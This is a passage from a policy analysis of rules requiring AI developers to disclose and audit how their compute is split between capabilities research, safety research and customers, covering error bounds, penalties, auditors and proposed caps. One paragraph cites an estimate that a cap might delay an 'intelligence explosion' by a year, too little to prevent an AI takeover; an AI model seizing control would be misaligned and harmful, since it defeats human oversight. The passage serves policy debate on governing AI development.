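The company's total has stayed the same, but its capabilities work has grown by 39 million hours. The two ranges do not overlap, so the increase is larger than the errors. Most of the reassigned chips had been serving customers. Part of that service probably moved to partners, whose chips served the company's customers for 15 million more hours than in the first month.

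The transfers show that the apparent 43% increase in safety research is all existing work under a new label. If the auditor rejects the label, the capabilities total for the second month rises to 207 million hours, or 57.5%.

| Kind of shift | Field that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Chips move from customers to staff agents | Separate line for internal inference |
| Customers move to a partner's service | Compute outside the total |
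| Work gets a new label | Transfers marked as relabelled |
| More customer conversations feed into training | Separate line for that service |
| Spare chips start work | Idle |
| Unlisted work may be growing | Residual |
| R&D grows while its share falls | Amounts alongside shares |
| A fleet appears to grow because the company rates its chips differently | Conversion rates |

### Public or confidential

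VCAD would make the allocation public, but Lifland considers this less essential than verification. An overseer can enforce a rule using confidential figures. Publication mainly helps build trust between companies, since a company that slows its research can then prove it to its rivals. Dean and Larsen hope that this could start a "race to the top".

Two versions of the report could serve both aims. The public version could look like the sample and appear one quarter late, which would make it less useful to a rival trying to time its own training runs. The overseer would get a current version that also separated rollouts from staff agents, named each provider and identified the relabelled projects.

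IFP generally prefers public disclosure too, but it wants companies to publish their compute breakdowns voluntarily and reserves legal mandates for information about risk management. A voluntary system would be quicker to start and would give governments less power. However, companies with the most awkward figures could stay silent, while those that published would give their rivals useful information and get nothing in return. That conflicts with one of IFP's criteria, that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and a mandate for every large developer would avoid the problem.

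The FRONTIER Act, a bill that IFP discusses, could include such a mandate. Introduced in July 2026, it would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An amendment could add a table of compute by use. Like the energy bills, the act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027, but a new version could include the table from the start.

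### Who checks the report

An auditor needs access, technical skill and independence. The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access, ranging from public information and written questions, through the access an employee has to company systems, to a permanent place inside the company and direct measurement of its chips. It writes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. An auditor of allocation would probably need similar access, because identifying a job's purpose often requires plans and code that only staff can see.

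Few organisations could do this work today. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rapidly rising compute costs are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast with the AI writers Nathan Lambert and Jasmine Sun, raises the concern that METR has a "monopoly on trust". IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's hub for evaluating AI, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies.

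Accountants could compare invoices, leases and chip-hours, leaving AI specialists free to examine disputed categories. If each company chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on research would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is a projection for a proposed system, so it should not be read as a measured error rate. Their summary of the claim also leaves open what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a great deal under a cap. Suppose that a company reports that exactly 15% of its compute went to capabilities work:

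| Meaning of a 6% error | Highest possible true share | Excess over a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of the reported capabilities work | 15.9% | 6% |
| 6% of all the company's compute | 21% | 40% |

A cautious drafter would plan for the second meaning. The company in the earlier error budget could do a training run of about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP with 6% of a quarter's compute.

The rule should define error as the largest share of total compute that could be missing from the report or in the wrong category, and require the auditor to give a confidence level. In the second month of the sample, the upper end of the range is 21 million hours above the reported capabilities total. That difference is 5.8% of all compute but 10.4% of the capabilities total, so a company free to choose the denominator could make the same audit look almost twice as precise.

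### The cost of a false report

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a specific regulation. Financial disclosures mainly apply to companies that sell securities to the public, so a specific regulation would treat public and private developers more equally.

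Penalties should increase with the amount of compute misreported. A company that hid 5% of a fleet of one million chips for 90 days would conceal 108 million chip-hours, worth $324 million at $3 each. It might accept a fixed fine of a few million dollars as a business expense.

The rule should treat honest mistakes differently from deliberate misreporting, or companies will hesitate to correct them. It could waive the penalty for errors within the reported range. To keep companies from reporting very wide ranges just to avoid penalties, an overseer enforcing a cap could judge compliance by the upper end of the range.

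Liability would not stop every false report. Dean and Larsen warn that executives could still deceive, and that conspiracies could form without the knowledge of a company's leaders. But they expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully once they are responsible for them. Requiring a named executive to sign the report would strengthen the incentive to check.

Whistleblowers could reveal some of what auditors miss. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and good protections for them might be enough to verify an allocation if penalties were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would protect people who report legal violations or public dangers. It might not protect an employee who exposed a false figure in a voluntary allocation report.

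### Objections to disclosure

Companies have good reason to keep these figures private. If a rival saw internal inference rise from 10% to 25% of a company's compute, it could infer that the company's agents had become useful enough to run at scale. IFP replies that the public interest in how companies automate their research outweighs such concerns. That is a judgement about priorities, and the company would still lose some competitive advantage. Broad categories and delayed publication would reduce the loss, and a rule that covered every large developer would spread it evenly. Anthropic's prospectus already contains enough information for outsiders to estimate a rough split, so publishing the sample's coarser figures would not be a complete break with current practice.

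Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in nine months, so an audit that cost $25 million a year would add only about 0.1% to its compute bill. An allocation report does not need much more expensive methods, such as cryptographic proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. According to Help Net Security, the company's FlashProve prototype can commit to a model's parameters in about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving each reply still takes a lot of computation. Such proofs would be more relevant to a rule about which models staff may use internally.

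Any target also encourages companies to relabel their work. The sample's transfers, project descriptions and line for research with both purposes make this harder but do not prevent it. The AI Futures Project proposes changing the incentive by requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less relevant to their most advanced models. The group would therefore begin with about 5% of compute, allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and expand the requirement only if it worked.

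A government could misuse the reports to punish a company it disliked or to steer compute towards its own projects. Numerical rules offer some protection. The AI Futures Project argues that they apply to every large developer equally and that corruption is easier to spot under them than under a system based on an assessor's opinion of risk. The protection is weaker when an official has to decide what counts as capabilities work. Published definitions and a right of appeal would limit that discretion. The detailed logs could also stay with the company and its auditor, so that the government would receive only the totals it needed.

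Some critics object because they oppose any slowdown in AI development. Faster progress could bring new medicines and economic growth, as IFP points out. Others fear that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. These estimates depend on how much China gains from copying, which is hard to measure.

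A disclosure rule does not slow anyone's research, so people who oppose a slowdown can still support it. They are understandably suspicious, though, because Lifland openly describes VCAD as a first step towards slowing AI development. A legislature could address this by giving the overseer no power to limit research under the disclosure law, so that any cap would need a separate vote.

### Caps and minimum shares

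The case for disclosure is that the public, investors and governments need to know what companies are doing with their chips. A cap is much harder to justify, because its supporters must show that the research is dangerous, that slowing it would help, and that the cap would not cause greater harm. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI, including delays to the internal use of new models, needs verified allocation figures. But the figures would be useful even if no government ever adopted a cap.

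Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI research. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to prepare a more durable policy. They favour the cap, and their estimate depends on uncertain forecasts of AI progress, so it is weak evidence for choosing 15% over another figure.

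The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal sets minimum shares instead. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research.

| Rule | Most that could go to capabilities R&D | What the auditor must check |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15% for capabilities | 15% | Which work improves capabilities |
| At least 70% for customers | 30% | Which work serves customers |
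| At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | 5%, plus gains from the safety research | Which work serves customers, and whether the company published the rest |
| 100% for customers | 0% | Which work serves customers |

The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute to them would. It treats the rule that 100% of compute must go to customers as a temporary pause on improving models.

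A minimum share of compute for customers is easier to check than a cap on capabilities research, because the auditor does not have to separate safety research from capabilities research. The company would also keep its revenue. The main weakness is that serving customers can produce training data, so the proposal would ban companies from training on it. The minimum could also discourage safety work. In Dean and Larsen's example, serving customers takes 51% of compute after reallocation and capabilities R&D takes 19%. The company could reach 70% for customers by giving them all the compute it uses for capabilities R&D. If it wanted to keep much of that research, it would have to cut its safety research, safeguards or idle capacity instead.

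A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as a fleet grows. OpenAI's data-centre capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2025, and newer chips do more work per watt. If a company's compute quadrupled in a year under a 15% cap, its capabilities work could use 4 × 15% = 60% of the company's original compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work used 66% before reallocation, so it would nearly return to its earlier amount, though it would have reached 264% without a cap. The AI Futures Project has a related concern that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when a delay is less valuable. To hold the amount of capabilities work steady, an overseer would have to set the cap in chip-hours or lower the percentage as the fleet grew.
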